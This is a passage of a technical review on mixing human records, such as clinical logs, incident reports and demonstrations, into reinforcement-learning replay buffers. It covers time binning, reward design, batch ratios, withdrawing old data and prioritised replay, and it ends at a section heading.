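Any error in the simulator also enters the buffer as if it were a fact about patients. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates its training data in simulators, trains an agent offline and tests it in the same simulators. Because it holds some patients back for testing, it can show whether a policy works on new virtual patients, but not whether the simulated patients respond to drugs as real ones do.

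The log also usually contains only one action for each situation, which caused the problem in the insulin example. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a way to add the missing alternative. Its program checks whether the agent's chosen action would lead to a state from which a backup policy could not recover. If so, the program stores that state and action in the buffer with a large negative reward. The agent instead takes a safe action from a planner, which also goes into the buffer.

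For the insulin rule, the buffer would then contain "glucose 65, continue insulin, reward −100" alongside the example of suspending insulin. That would correct the agent's preference without putting anyone at risk. However, a designer has to choose the −100, and the method needs a program that can predict which states are unrecoverable, which is much harder for a patient than for a simulated robot.

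### Cutting patient records into time steps

Patient records contain what clinicians did and how patients responded, including in unusual cases, but the measurements are irregularly timed. A nurse may measure glucose twice in ten minutes and then not again for three hours, while most algorithms expect evenly spaced steps. Researchers therefore usually divide each record into windows of equal length and average the data in each, which they call binning or temporal resampling. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used resampled data.

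Suppose an intensive-care patient receives 2 units of insulin an hour. Her glucose is 130 at 8:30, 110 at 9:30 and 62 at 10:40. A nurse stops the infusion at 10:48, and by 11:40 her glucose has recovered to 98. The original record is therefore an example of the insulin rule being applied.

With one-hour bins, the action for the hour from 10:00 is the average infusion rate, which is 1.6 units because the pump ran for 48 minutes. The state is the average of the previous hour's readings, which is 110. This method is recommended because it keeps anything measured after an action out of the state that preceded it. The next state is the average for the hour from 10:00, which is 62. The stored transition therefore describes a patient with healthy glucose whose insulin was slightly reduced and whose glucose then fell to 62, so the low reading that made the nurse act is recorded as a result of the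 action.

With a four-hour bin from 8:00 to noon, the readings average 100 and the infusion averages 1.4 units, so the binned record shows neither the low reading nor the decision to stop the infusion.

Frost and colleagues measured how often time binning reverses the order of cause and effect in MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records from Massachusetts. Among 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions, they found 39,342 cases in which staff responded to high glucose by raising the infusion rate and 2,049 in which staff responded to low glucose by lowering the rate or stopping the infusion. The median delays were 14 and 8 minutes, respectively. Binning reversed the order in more than 70% of these pairs, and wider bins reversed more. A high figure is expected with such short delays, because a measurement and a response 14 minutes apart fall within the same clock hour about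 77% of the time.

### A trial on virtual patients

Frost and colleagues used 30 virtual patients from the UVA/Padova simulator to test whether these distortions harm the agent. They used 18 for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. They changed the simulator so that decisions came at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours.

An agent trained by trial and error took the place of the clinician. The researchers deliberately chose a version that reached only 70–80% of the agent's best performance, which left room for improvement. It generated 10 million transitions, from which they made several datasets. One kept the original decision times. Another treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, so a dose held for an hour became six identical decisions. The others averaged the data into two-hour or four-hour bins.

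They then trained three offline algorithms 50 times each on every dataset: behaviour cloning, conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning. Conservative Q-learning lowers the values of actions that the data do not support, and implicit Q-learning avoids using those values, so both address the ungrounded values that Hester and colleagues described.

When trained on data with the original timing, both Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. When trained on four-hour bins, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician whose data they had learned from, and up to 60% worse than the same algorithms trained on unprocessed data. Results for two-hour bins fell in between, and no agent trained on binned data outperformed the clinician. Treating every ten minutes as a decision reduced performance less, but only implicit Q-learning outperformed the clinician, and only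 modestly. An agent trained this way chooses doses as if it could correct them ten minutes later, even though the next decision may be two hours away.

Off-policy evaluation, the usual safety check, estimates from recorded data how well a policy would do without running it, but it did not catch the problem. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on unprocessed data, but on binned data it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved, because it used the same distorted transitions as the training. In the review of 50 studies, 45 relied only on retrospective evaluation and 43 had resampled data, so at least 38 did both.

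Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original intervals and changing the learning target to

$$r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\, V(s')$$

where $\Delta t$ is the number of time steps until the next decision, $V(s')$ is the value of the state at that point, and $r$ adds up the discounted rewards in between. For a dose held for an hour, or six steps, the discount is 0.99⁶ = 0.94. Both Q-learning methods used this target, and on evenly spaced data it becomes the ordinary one.

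The 60% figure may not hold on real wards. The simulated decisions came 65 minutes apart on average, so a four-hour bin merged three or four of them. Binning should do less damage where clinicians decide less often. The simulated intervals were also random, whereas nurses return sooner to patients who are getting worse. Real timing may therefore be more informative, and losing it through binning may do more harm.

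### Who decides what counts as a good outcome?

Recent work has used much larger and richer clinical records, but these records still contain no reward. In *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 46 studies and identified defining the reward as a significant challenge. Survival is an obvious choice, but patients also care about side effects, cost and quality of life, and a treatment that helps this week may do harm over a year.

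The ventilator study *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how much designers have to decide. A mechanical ventilator breathes for a patient who can't, and poor settings can injure the lungs. The team worked with clinicians to choose 26 variables for the state, such as blood pressure, oxygen levels and age, and six ventilator settings for the action. They rejected survival as the only reward because it depends on many things besides the ventilator.

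The reward has three parts. At each step, the agent earns up to 1 point for keeping seven of the patient's measurements in a safe range, with blood pH counting twice as much as heart rate. It also loses 1 point per step, so it gains nothing by keeping a stable patient on the ventilator. The third part depends on the number of ventilator-free days, usually counted over the first 28 days.

Yousuf and colleagues count the days between a patient coming off the ventilator and dying as ventilator-free days, while some other researchers give such patients zero. Under their definition, a patient who comes off the ventilator on day 5 and dies on day 15 scores 10 ventilator-free days, and one who needs it for 20 days and survives scores 8. They chose this definition to separate these deaths from deaths on the ventilator, but the choice is a value judgment that data cannot settle.

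Dividing the six settings into ranges gives 26,880 combinations, of which only 1,870 occur in the records. Yousuf and colleagues removed the rest from the agent's options, reasoning that clinicians avoid them because they are unsafe. This prevents the agent from choosing an action whose value nobody can estimate. But a combination can also be missing because it is unfamiliar, and nobody can tell from the records which reason applies.

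A registry of one-off treatments is easier to convert because each patient contributes one treatment and one result, so there is no timeline to divide into steps. Higgins, Nyssen and colleagues (2025), in *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence*, trained on 38,049 patients' first-line treatments for a stomach infection that can cause cancer, taken from a European registry. The state contains details such as age, allergies and country, the action is a drug combination, and the outcome is whether the infection cleared.

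Treatment succeeded in 94.1% of cases when the clinician's choice matched the agent's recommendation, and in 88.1% when it did not. Only 2,988 patients, about 8% of the total, were in the first group. In a separate set of 7,186 patients, just 128 had received the recommended treatment, and it succeeded in 92.8% of them. The patients whose treatment matched may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their recovery, so the six-point gap is not an estimate of what the agent would achieve in a clinic.

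Some researchers have tried to automate parts of the conversion. *medR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) uses large language models to design and check rewards built from survival, confidence and competence. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generates artificial treatment histories and adds them to the real ones. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses records of arthritis and sepsis care to estimate how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment in each state, which importance sampling requires. In each case a model's output fills a gap in the record, and the resulting data can look as complete as if a nurse had recorded all of it.

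### Guidelines as limits on a ventilator

None of these conversions makes an agent obey a guideline. In *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care* (2024), den Hengst, Otten and colleagues therefore kept the guidelines out of the data and translated them by hand into constraints. They trained an agent on ventilation records from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the same hospital database. A filter blocked actions that violated the guidelines' limits on ventilator settings. A shaping reward, which is an extra reward that guides learning, favored the patient conditions that the guidelines describe as desirable.

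They tested the filter after training, when it removes forbidden actions from the finished policy, and during training, when it also changes the learned values. Suppose the best permitted action in the next state is worth 0.6 and a forbidden one is worth 0.9. Without the filter during training, the Q-learning target uses 0.9, so the agent values the current state for an action it won't be allowed to take. With the filter, the target uses 0.6.

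Both versions chose safe actions more often than the unconstrained agent, with a limited reduction in the estimated reward, which reflected survival after 90 days. The increase in safe actions was nearly guaranteed, because "safe" here means complying with the guideline and the filter blocks everything else. The survival estimate is less certain because it came from off-policy evaluation, and the effective sample size, a measure of how many recorded cases effectively contributed to the estimate, was low for the learned policies. The shaping reward had no positive effect.

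An engineer might have been able to replace the filter with replay data, either by running the guideline on a lung simulator or by selecting the moments in the records when clinicians followed it. Those moments might be few, since Yousuf and colleagues note that clinicians worldwide follow protective-ventilation protocols poorly. And if the guideline permits a range of settings, the engineer would have to choose which of them to log.

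Replay data could still help the agent learn which permitted setting suits which patient, because transitions record how patients responded to each one, while a filter treats all permitted settings alike. If a guideline is wrong for some group of patients, their outcomes could also outweigh it, as long as the data include cases where clinicians departed from it.

But replay data couldn't guarantee that the agent avoids a forbidden setting. If the buffer contains only compliant transitions, no data supports the agent's value estimates for forbidden settings, as with continuing insulin at 65. If it also contains violations, the agent will rate a dangerous setting highly when it usually turned out well, as the delivery cart did with crossing at full speed. A hospital that needs a limit to hold every time would have to keep the filter and use replay data to choose among the settings the filter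 allows. Replay data also couldn't replace the shaping reward, because a transition records the condition the patient reached, while the reward determines how good that condition is.

### Incident reports and hazard logs

Incident reports look like a natural source of the dangerous transitions that protocols and good clinicians avoid. Verhoef and Lu (2023), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Responses in Care Processes*, came closest to fully converting such records into replay data, using 21,384 reports of aggression by people with intellectual disabilities in Dutch residential care. The state is the type of aggression (verbal, against objects, against other people or against oneself), and the action is the staff's response, such as talking to the client or secluding them. The next state is the client's next reported incident, or a calm final state if there was none within nine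 days, a limit that came from a behavioural expert.

The dataset contained 14,676 incidents after excluding incomplete sequences, reports without a recorded response and one rare response. When staff had reported several responses to one incident, the dataset included only the most common one.

Verhoef and Lu took the rewards from the literature on aggression. The calm final state scored 1, physical aggression against a person −4, and seclusion −2. If we add the action and outcome scores, secluding a client who then stays calm scores −1, while doing nothing and getting verbal aggression scores 0. The learned policies consisted entirely of talking to the client and taking no action, which Verhoef and Lu note is to be expected because these two responses carry no penalty.

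The agent learned by trial and error in a model built from the frequencies in the reports, so no client was involved. Over all the data, Q-learning scored slightly worse than always using the staff's most common response, at −1.127 against −1.105. On sequences of three or more incidents, it scored slightly better, at −7.266 against −7.342. For those sequences, it recommended taking no action after self-injury, whereas staff usually talked to the client. A care home should be very wary of that advice, because staff may have done nothing mainly when the injury was slight, and the state had no variable for severity.

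Risk records often lack context. *Cause Identification from Aviation Safety Incident Reports* (2014) used 140,599 reports from the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The reports' fixed fields cover the time, place, aircraft and consequences, and a program can read these straight into a table. Only the free text contains the factors behind the incident, so the pilot's reason for acting would have to come from there.

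In *The Case for Negative Data*, Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem with US road-crash reports, which they judged unusable for training a policy directly. The reports are short and written in the third person, and they have no sensor data. The team used a language model to rewrite each report from the driver's point of view and extract the road, the vehicle's action, the obstacles and whether there was a collision. Their system then looked up similar reports, along with ordinary driving records, to help a vision-language model judge whether a proposed action was unsafe, safe or reasonable.

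With both ordinary driving records and crash reports, the system recognised 53% of reasonable actions, up from 24% with no records, but the share of unsafe actions it recognised fell from 72% to 50%. With driving records alone it recognised 68% of unsafe actions, so adding crash reports made it miss more dangers, although it also raised far fewer false alarms. Many of the errors came from scenes for which it found no closely similar crash report, and it seems to have treated the lack of a match as a sign of safety. The system only judged actions and had no replay buffer, but an agent could make the same mistake if its buffer covered only the accidents that happened to be on file.

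A crash report also doesn't show what would have happened if the driver had acted differently, such as by braking instead of accelerating into another car. Patrikar and colleagues had their model propose other actions and look up precedents for each, which cut the share of unsafe actions it classified as reasonable from 36% to 24%. To add an alternative action to a replay buffer, someone would still need to simulate it, because a similar crash elsewhere does not give the next state in this one.

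Uneventful cases are the hardest gap to fill. Suppose a register contains 40 crashes by drivers overtaking in the rain. A buffer with only those transitions implies that overtaking in the rain always ends in a crash. If 20,000 other drivers did it safely, the true rate is 0.2%, but the register leaves them out because safe trips aren't reported. *Domain-Enhanced Dual-Branch Model for Efficient and Interpretable Accident Anticipation* (2025) faced this problem with 573 reports of accidents involving autonomous vehicles. It used GPT-4 to write matching reports of normal driving, and redid any that contained risky behaviour. That balances the two classes, but it also removes the near misses and harmless risks that an agent would need in order to learn where danger begins.

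Safety standards can cover accidents that nobody has reported yet. *ICAT* (2026), which tests whether AI models can predict physical dangers, built a bank of 350 risk descriptions, 42 from incident reports and 308 from standards and guidance, such as advice never to put water on burning magnesium. Those 308 are protocols, like the insulin rule, and are missing the same parts.

A hazard log may be more useful for labelling transitions than for producing them. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapted an engineering method of hazard analysis to a delivery drone. One hazard is the drone coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. A computer can check this at every step of a simulated flight, so the simulator could supply the full state, the alternatives and the uneventful flights, and the hazard analysis could supply the label. *RL-STPA* instead feeds hazards back through the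 reward and the training curriculum. Its drone learned with PPO, an on-policy method, so there was no replay buffer to seed.

An entry in an organisation's risk register is even less like a transition than an incident report is, because it describes a type of event. For example, "Pump left suspended after low glucose, likelihood 3, impact 4" doesn't describe a particular patient or a sequence of events. A designer might use the impact score to help set a penalty and the likelihood to help decide how often to simulate the event. General searches of the machine-learning literature have found no study that seeds a replay buffer from an actual risk register, though an example may exist in the specialist literature on finance, aviation or process control.

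### Which agents go on to act?

Most of the clinical studies use the same algorithms as a seeded agent, but their agents never add their own transitions. Studies in which the agent then acts are mainly in simulation and robotics.

| Study | Source of the data | Does the agent act while it learns? |
|---|---|---|
| Higgins and colleagues | Treatment registry | No |
| Yousuf and colleagues | Intensive-care records | No |
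| den Hengst and colleagues | Intensive-care records, with guideline constraints | No |
| Frost and colleagues | Log of a simulated clinician | No; it acts only in the final simulated test |
| *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* | Log of a PID controller | No; it acts only in simulated tests |
| Verhoef and Lu | Incident reports | Only in a model built from the reports |
| Lipton and colleagues | Log of a rule-based program | Yes, after seeding |
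| *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Penalised actions and a planner's replacements | Yes; the data arrive during training |

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) also studied an agent that acts, a simulated car, and seeded its replay buffer with 1,000 manually marked transitions before training.

*Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (2026) describes a newer robotics design in which one agent learns by trial and error and another takes over when safety requires it. Each agent stores its experience in its own buffer, and the learning agent trains on batches drawn from both. The safety agent's transitions come from the same robot in the same surroundings, so they avoid most of the gaps in protocols and reports. They record the full state, the real timing and what happened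 next, but only for dangers the safety agent could recognise.

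## How much human data should each training batch contain?

Engineers store human transitions in one of two ways, as Li, Ni and colleagues explain in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025). With a shared buffer, the human transitions go in first and the agent adds its own, so the human share (the fraction of a training batch made up of human transitions) shrinks as the agent gathers experience. With separate buffers, one holds the human transitions permanently, the other collects the agent's, and the algorithm draws a chosen fraction of every batch from each buffer.

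Suppose there are 10,000 human transitions and the algorithm draws batches of 256 uniformly at random. The table compares a shared buffer with an equal split, where two buffers each supply half the batch.

| Agent transitions stored | Human transitions per batch, shared buffer | Human transitions per batch, equal split | How often the equal split replays each human transition, relative to each agent transition |
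|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 233 | 128 | 0.1 times |
| 10,000 | 128 | 128 | Equally often |
| 90,000 | 26 | 128 | 9 times |
| 990,000 | 2.6 | 128 | 99 times |

If the algorithm draws one batch per step, each human transition in the shared buffer appears about 1,200 times over the 990,000 steps, with half of those appearances in the first 90,000. With an equal split, it appears about 12,700 times at a constant rate, but the network also has about ten times as many chances to memorise the human data.

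### One demonstration in 256

In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) used an agent called R2D3 to test what share of each training batch should come from human demonstrations. The agent attempted eight tasks in a simulated 3D world, where it saw only what was in front of it and the objects' colours and positions changed with every attempt. In one task, it had to find a bat, knock a ball off a pedestal and carry the ball to a sensor, which opened the door to the reward. Three people recorded 100 demonstrations per task.

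R2D3 trains on batches of 32 short sequences. Each sequence has a probability, called the demo ratio, of coming from a demonstration, so the ratio can be smaller than 1/32. Gulcehre and colleagues trained 120 agents, five for each combination of four ratios and six tasks. Lower ratios consistently did better. A ratio of 1/256, which gives an average of one demonstration every eight batches, was best on four tasks. On the other two, the ratio made little difference.

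R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks, while the same agent without demonstrations never earned a positive reward on any of them in at least ten billion steps. On the ball task, R2D3 was picking up the bat before it had earned any reward, so even a tiny share of human data can steer exploration. A hundred demonstrations of that task contain about 49,000 frames, so at a ratio of 1/256 their share of each batch is still hundreds of times their share of everything the agent experienced.

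Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that larger ratios make the agent overfit to the demonstrations. One of their extra experiments suggests that adding new demonstrations can help more than replaying old ones often. R2D3 had failed completely on a throwing task for which only 54% of the demonstrations succeeded. After the researchers added 30 more demonstrations, every run solved the task.

*Mixing Human Demonstrations with Self-Exploration in Experience Replay for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein and Cosgun, 2021) reports a very different result on a simpler task, steering around nine obstacles to a goal. It compares training with 0%, 50% and 100% human data. Human data alone gave the fastest learning and the shortest routes, and the even mixture did worst on both success and route length. However, the people steered with on/off keys, while the agent's actions could also take any value in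 between. Klein and Cosgun acknowledge that this may explain the poor result at 50%, so their experiment is weak evidence against mixing.

### How the equal split became the default

In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) proposed RLPD, which takes half of every batch from old data and half from the agent's own experience. It uses no pre-training and no loss that rewards copying the old actions.

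One study compared an equal split, in which half of each batch comes from existing data and half from the agent's own experience, with a single shared buffer seeded with the existing data. With a few human demonstrations of tasks for a simulated hand, the equal split improved exploration in one task and made results steadier in another. With a large amount of mediocre data, the shared buffer helped at first but then held the agent back, probably because the agent's own transitions were too rare in the batches. If an engineer seeds a shared buffer with a million old transitions, the agent's own make up only about 9% of a batch after its first 100,000 steps. The equal split keeps a small set of human data from becoming too rare in the batches and a large set from crowding out the agent's new experience.

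The exact share mattered little in these tests. Taking a quarter of each batch from old data slightly improved the final result on one walking task, but made learning slower and less consistent when rewards were rare. This seems to conflict with R2D3, where a share of 1/256 worked best, but the length of training may explain part of the difference. R2D3 trained for billions of steps on tasks that changed every time, so a large share would have repeated the same 100 demonstrations an enormous number of times. Ball and colleagues ran their maze experiments for only 300,000 steps.

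The equal split was not enough to make learning stable. On difficult tasks, ungrounded values sometimes made the estimates grow without limit. RLPD prevents this with layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network before the last layer turns them into a value. If $\psi(s,a)$ is the rescaled vector and $w$ the last layer's weights,

$$|Q(s,a)| = |w^{\top}\,\mathrm{relu}(\psi(s,a))| \le \|w\|\,\|\psi(s,a)\| \le \|w\|$$

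Relu replaces negative entries with zero, so it cannot make the vector longer. The rescaling keeps the vector's length at 1 or less. With weights of 3 and 4, for example, $\|w\|$ is 5, so no action can have a value above 5, even if it is unlike anything in the data.

To test this, Ball and colleagues kept only the 22 human demonstrations out of 500 recorded runs. RLPD still did better than the best earlier method, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any task. DQfD's margin loss pushes the values of untried actions below the value of the human's action. Layer normalisation instead limits how wrong those values can be and leaves the agent free to try the actions. That freedom is useful in a simulator, but a dangerous action could still have the highest value within the limit.

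The equal split then spread to other systems. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for training robots, adopted RLPD and its half-and-half batches, and *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* still uses the same ratio. But *ROAD* (2026) reviews these mixing rules, argues that no single sampling strategy works everywhere, and proposes learning the mixture instead.

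### Should the agent keep the data or trust its pre-training?

Many agents also pre-train on the old data before they act. The engineer can then have the agent keep replaying the data, or drop them and rely on what the pre-trained policy has learned. Published results conflict on which works better. On one maze task, a method that discarded the data clearly beat RLPD, but RLPD did much better on a task where a simulated hand moves a ball.

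Li and colleagues explain the conflict by comparing the average return of the pre-trained policy with that of the runs in the dataset. They recommend staying close to whichever is higher. They use a statistical test with a margin of 0.05 to sort cases into three regimes, in which the policy is superior, comparable or inferior to the data.

They tested the rule in 63 settings, pairing each of 21 combinations of task and dataset with three pre-training methods. In each setting, they compared the better of two methods that protect the policy with the better of two that fill half of every batch with the old data. One way to protect the policy is to let it act for 5,000 steps before any further training, so that its first updates use data from its own behaviour.

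| Pre-trained policy compared with the data | Predicted winner | Settings | Prediction correct | Opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | Protecting the policy | 32 | 24 | 2 |
| Comparable | Neither | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Inferior | Replaying the data | 23 | 19 | 1 |

The rule was right in 45 settings and favored the wrong approach in only three. In six of the eight settings in the comparable regime, where the rule appears to fail, the average gap between the two approaches was below 0.1.

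In one example from Li and colleagues, an agent with an inferior policy dropped the data. Its TD loss on the old transitions rose above 1,000 within the first 100,000 steps, and its value estimates for them diverged. With a superior policy, the loss peaked near 100 and the values did not diverge. In both cases, dropping the data made the agent forget the old transitions but let it fit its new experience more closely.

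They express this trade-off as a sum:

$$\text{best performance} = \text{prior} + \text{stability} + \text{plasticity}$$

The prior is the higher of the two starting returns. Stability measures how far performance falls below the prior during training, as zero or a negative number, and plasticity measures the rise from the lowest point to the highest. If the prior is 60 and performance falls to 45 before climbing to 80, stability is −15, plasticity is 35, and the three terms sum to 80. The drop to 45 doesn't matter in a simulator, but on a hospital ward patients would receive the treatment that scored 45.

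This test is hard to apply to safety-critical human data because measuring the pre-trained policy's return normally requires running the policy. A hospital would have to estimate the return from records instead, and Frost and colleagues found that time binning can inflate such estimates. An inflated estimate could make an inferior policy look superior, leading the hospital to discard the clinicians' data when the agent most needed it.

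The other problem is that average return measures how well the people in the data did, which can differ from how much the agent could learn from them. A buffer full of accidents has a very low average return, so anyone following the test would drop it. Li and colleagues mention the range of situations in the data as a secondary factor but leave it out of their rule. They also assume that the data come from the same environment the agent will face.

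### Weighting data by what the agent would do now

Song, Lee and Park (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, let the share change by itself. Old and new transitions go into one buffer, and each run (a recorded sequence of transitions) gets a weight that depends on how likely the current policy would be to take the same actions. Leaving aside some clipping of extreme probabilities, the weight of a run with $T$ actions is

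$$w = \Big(\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)^{\frac{1}{\lambda T}}$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the current policy chooses the recorded action. The formula takes the geometric mean of these probabilities, and the temperature $\lambda$ determines how strongly differences in the mean affect sampling. Every transition in the run gets this weight, and the algorithm recalculates all weights every 1,000 steps.

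Suppose the current policy would take each action in a human run with probability 0.1 and each action in one of its own recent runs with probability 0.6. The agent's transitions then have 1.4 times the weight of the human ones with $\lambda = 5$, and 36 times with $\lambda = 0.5$. Song and colleagues used both settings, depending on the learning algorithm.

They tested the method with three algorithms on standard simulated tasks. The scores below are averages over the three.

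| Old data | Shared buffer, uniform sampling | Equal split | Adaptive Replay Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running: random actions | 18.8 | 22.6 | 32.0 |
| Walking and running: an agent's replay buffer | 75.4 | 75.1 | 86.6 |
| Walking and running: medium skill | 70.3 | 82.3 | 86.7 |
| Walking and running: medium and expert skill | 97.5 | 97.7 | 100.3 |
| Mazes | 78.6 | 84.8 | 88.2 |

The gains were largest with poor data, where the agent's own share of the batch rose sharply during training. However, the method is sensitive to the upper limit on the clipped log-probabilities. When Song and colleagues raised this limit from 7 to 12 in a maze task, the score fell from 82 to 29.5 because the algorithm drew a small set of transitions too often.

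The agent does better on these benchmarks when it replays bad data less often, but the same sampling rule could also make it replay good human data less often. If 10,000 human transitions and 990,000 of the agent's own had the weights in the example, with $\lambda = 0.5$, only about one in 14 batches of 256 would contain a human transition. Uniform sampling would include an average of 2.6 per batch. An agent that had drifted away from a nurse's careful choices would therefore see those choices less and less often.

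With accident records, by contrast, as long as the agent is likely to repeat the action that caused the accident, that action's high probability raises the record's weight. The weight falls once the agent has learned to avoid the action. An engineer would want roughly this, but the weight covers a whole run. If a driver made one fatal decision after 99 ordinary ones, the ordinary decisions would almost entirely determine how often the agent sees the accident.

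### Withdrawing old data

Data recorded under conditions that no longer exist should be removed from the batch entirely. Suppose the delivery cart gets a smoother floor. Taking a bend at full speed was worth 10 on the old floor and is worth 2 on the new one, while slowing down is worth 5. If a fraction $p$ of the training samples for taking the bend fast come from the old floor, the estimated value of doing so settles near $2 + 8p$. With $p$ at one half, the estimate is 6, and the cart keeps taking the bend too fast. More training doesn't help if half the samples still come from the old floor. The cart slows down only when $p$ falls below 0.375.

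*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in more than 100 training runs on an arm that lifts a cube, a four-legged walker and a small race car. The old data came from simulators, not people, but they resemble the log of a protocol that engineers ran on simulated patients, because both contain a simulator's errors. All three robots did worse in reality than in simulation.

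According to As and colleagues, dropping the simulator's data immediately and training on real experience can start a downward spiral. The value estimates are wrong for the real robot, so the policy moves towards actions whose values are overestimated, and those actions take the robot into situations where the estimates are even worse.

They therefore started with half of each batch from the simulator and reduced its share linearly to zero over five episodes, or about 21 seconds of driving for the car. This brief use of simulator data made learning substantially faster and more stable. On the arm and the car, they also tried starting with 10% or 90% simulator data, and both worked as long as real data later made up most of each batch. Starting with less simulator data made learning faster but less stable.

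In addition to the withdrawal, they updated the policy only once for every 20 updates of the value estimates. If each update removes a tenth of the remaining error in the estimates, 90% of the error remains after one update but only 12% after 20, so the policy learns from much more accurate estimates. Without this delay and a lower learning rate for the policy, training failed to improve any of the three robots.

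Old data can also mislead the agent when the people who produced them performed badly. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), some human demonstrations never reached the goal. Two methods that trained the policy to imitate the demonstrations succeeded in 0% and 16.7% of tests, while two versions of the study's own method succeeded in 83.3% and 100%. The imitation loss probably did more harm here than replay alone would have, since Q-learning can give a demonstrated action a low value.

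Gradually reducing the human influence can limit such damage. *EaDex* (2026) trained robot hands on cheap, noisy demonstrations and reduced the rewards for imitating them as the hands learned to make stable contact with objects. Average success over nine tasks was 36.5%, compared with 23.5% when those rewards stayed fixed. *EaDex* used PPO, so it reduced the imitation reward rather than the amount of human data in a replay batch.

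Some training methods for language models have a similar schedule. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds worked examples to training problems with a probability that typically starts between 0.5 and 1 and falls linearly to zero, so the model must eventually solve the problems unaided. But the examples don't have to be written by people, and adding an example to a problem is different from replaying an expert's transitions. The method is therefore not evidence that developers now mix human-written expert traces into training batches the way RLPD mixes in old data.

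Fading works when the agent's own experience can replace the human data, but that experience can't replace accident records if the agent is never supposed to have the accident. Suppose 100 of the cart's 10,000 human transitions are crashes at the crossing, and the other 9,900 contain no fast crossings. The cart's own 990,000 transitions include 20,000 fast crossings that ended safely. As before, a safe crossing has a target of 3, a crash has a target of −9.8, and slowing down is worth 0.5.

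| Human share of the batch | Crashes among the samples of fast crossing | Value of crossing fast | What the cart prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | −1.2 | Slowing down |
| 25% | 14% | 1.2 | Crossing fast |
| 1% (shared buffer) | 0.5% | 2.9 | Crossing fast |
| 0% (after withdrawal) | 0% | 3.0 | Crossing fast |

Ball and colleagues found little difference in performance between shares of 25% and 50%, but here the same change determines whether the cart is cautious. An engineer could put the crashes in a third buffer with a fixed share of each batch, then remove the ordinary human data while the agent continues to train on the crashes.

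## Does prioritised replay pick the transitions that matter for safety?

Prioritised replay samples transitions according to a score that the algorithm updates as the agent learns, whereas an engineer who reserves part of every batch for crash records has to choose those records beforehand. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) proposed using the size of the TD error as the score, because an agent probably has most to learn from transitions that it predicts badly. DQfD sampled its demonstrations this way, and studies from 2026 still use the method as a baseline.

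### From TD error to sampling probability

Each transition $i$ has a priority $p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$, where $\delta_i$ is its TD error from the last time the algorithm drew it. The small constant $\epsilon$ gives a transition with no error some chance of selection. The probability of drawing transition $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly priority affects sampling. When $\alpha$ is 0, every transition is equally likely to be drawn, and when it is 1, a transition with twice the priority is twice as likely to be drawn. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the learning rate, which usually has the same letter. A new transition has no TD error yet, so the algorithm gives it the highest priority so far and usually draws it soon.

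Suppose a buffer holds a human record of a rare hazard, with a TD error of 0.1, and three of the agent's own transitions, with errors of 1.0, 2.0 and 0.9. The errors add up to 4.0, so with a prioritisation exponent of 1, the human record gets 0.1 / 4.0 = 2.5% of the samples, a tenth of its share under uniform sampling.

| Transition | TD error | Exponent 0 | Exponent 0.6 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1, with a bonus of 1.0 for human data |
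|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human record of a hazard | 0.1 | 25% | 7% | 2.5% | 22% |
| Agent's first | 1.0 | 25% | 27% | 25% | 20% |
| Agent's second | 2.0 | 25% | 41% | 50% | 40% |
| Agent's third | 0.9 | 25% | 25% | 22.5% | 18% |

Schaul and colleagues used an exponent of 0.6 for this version. They also tested a version that sets the priority to 1 divided by the transition's rank, so that one very large error cannot dominate the batch. With an exponent of 1, the rank-based version gives the hazard, which ranks fourth of four, a 12% chance of being sampled on each draw.

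The last column shows DQfD's remedy, which adds 1.0 to the priority of every demonstration. Schaul and colleagues had already suggested adjusting the priority of human expert data to keep enough of it in use. The bonus raises the hazard's share from 2.5% to 22%, but this share depends on the other errors. If the agent's three errors later fall to 0.1 each, the hazard takes 79% of the samples. If all the TD errors are a hundred times larger, as they might be with large rewards, the same bonus gives it only 2.7%. An engineer therefore has to choose the bonus to suit the scale of the rewards, and the human share still drifts during training. The bonus also goes to every human transition, including the thousands in which nothing happened.

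### A rare reward that looks common

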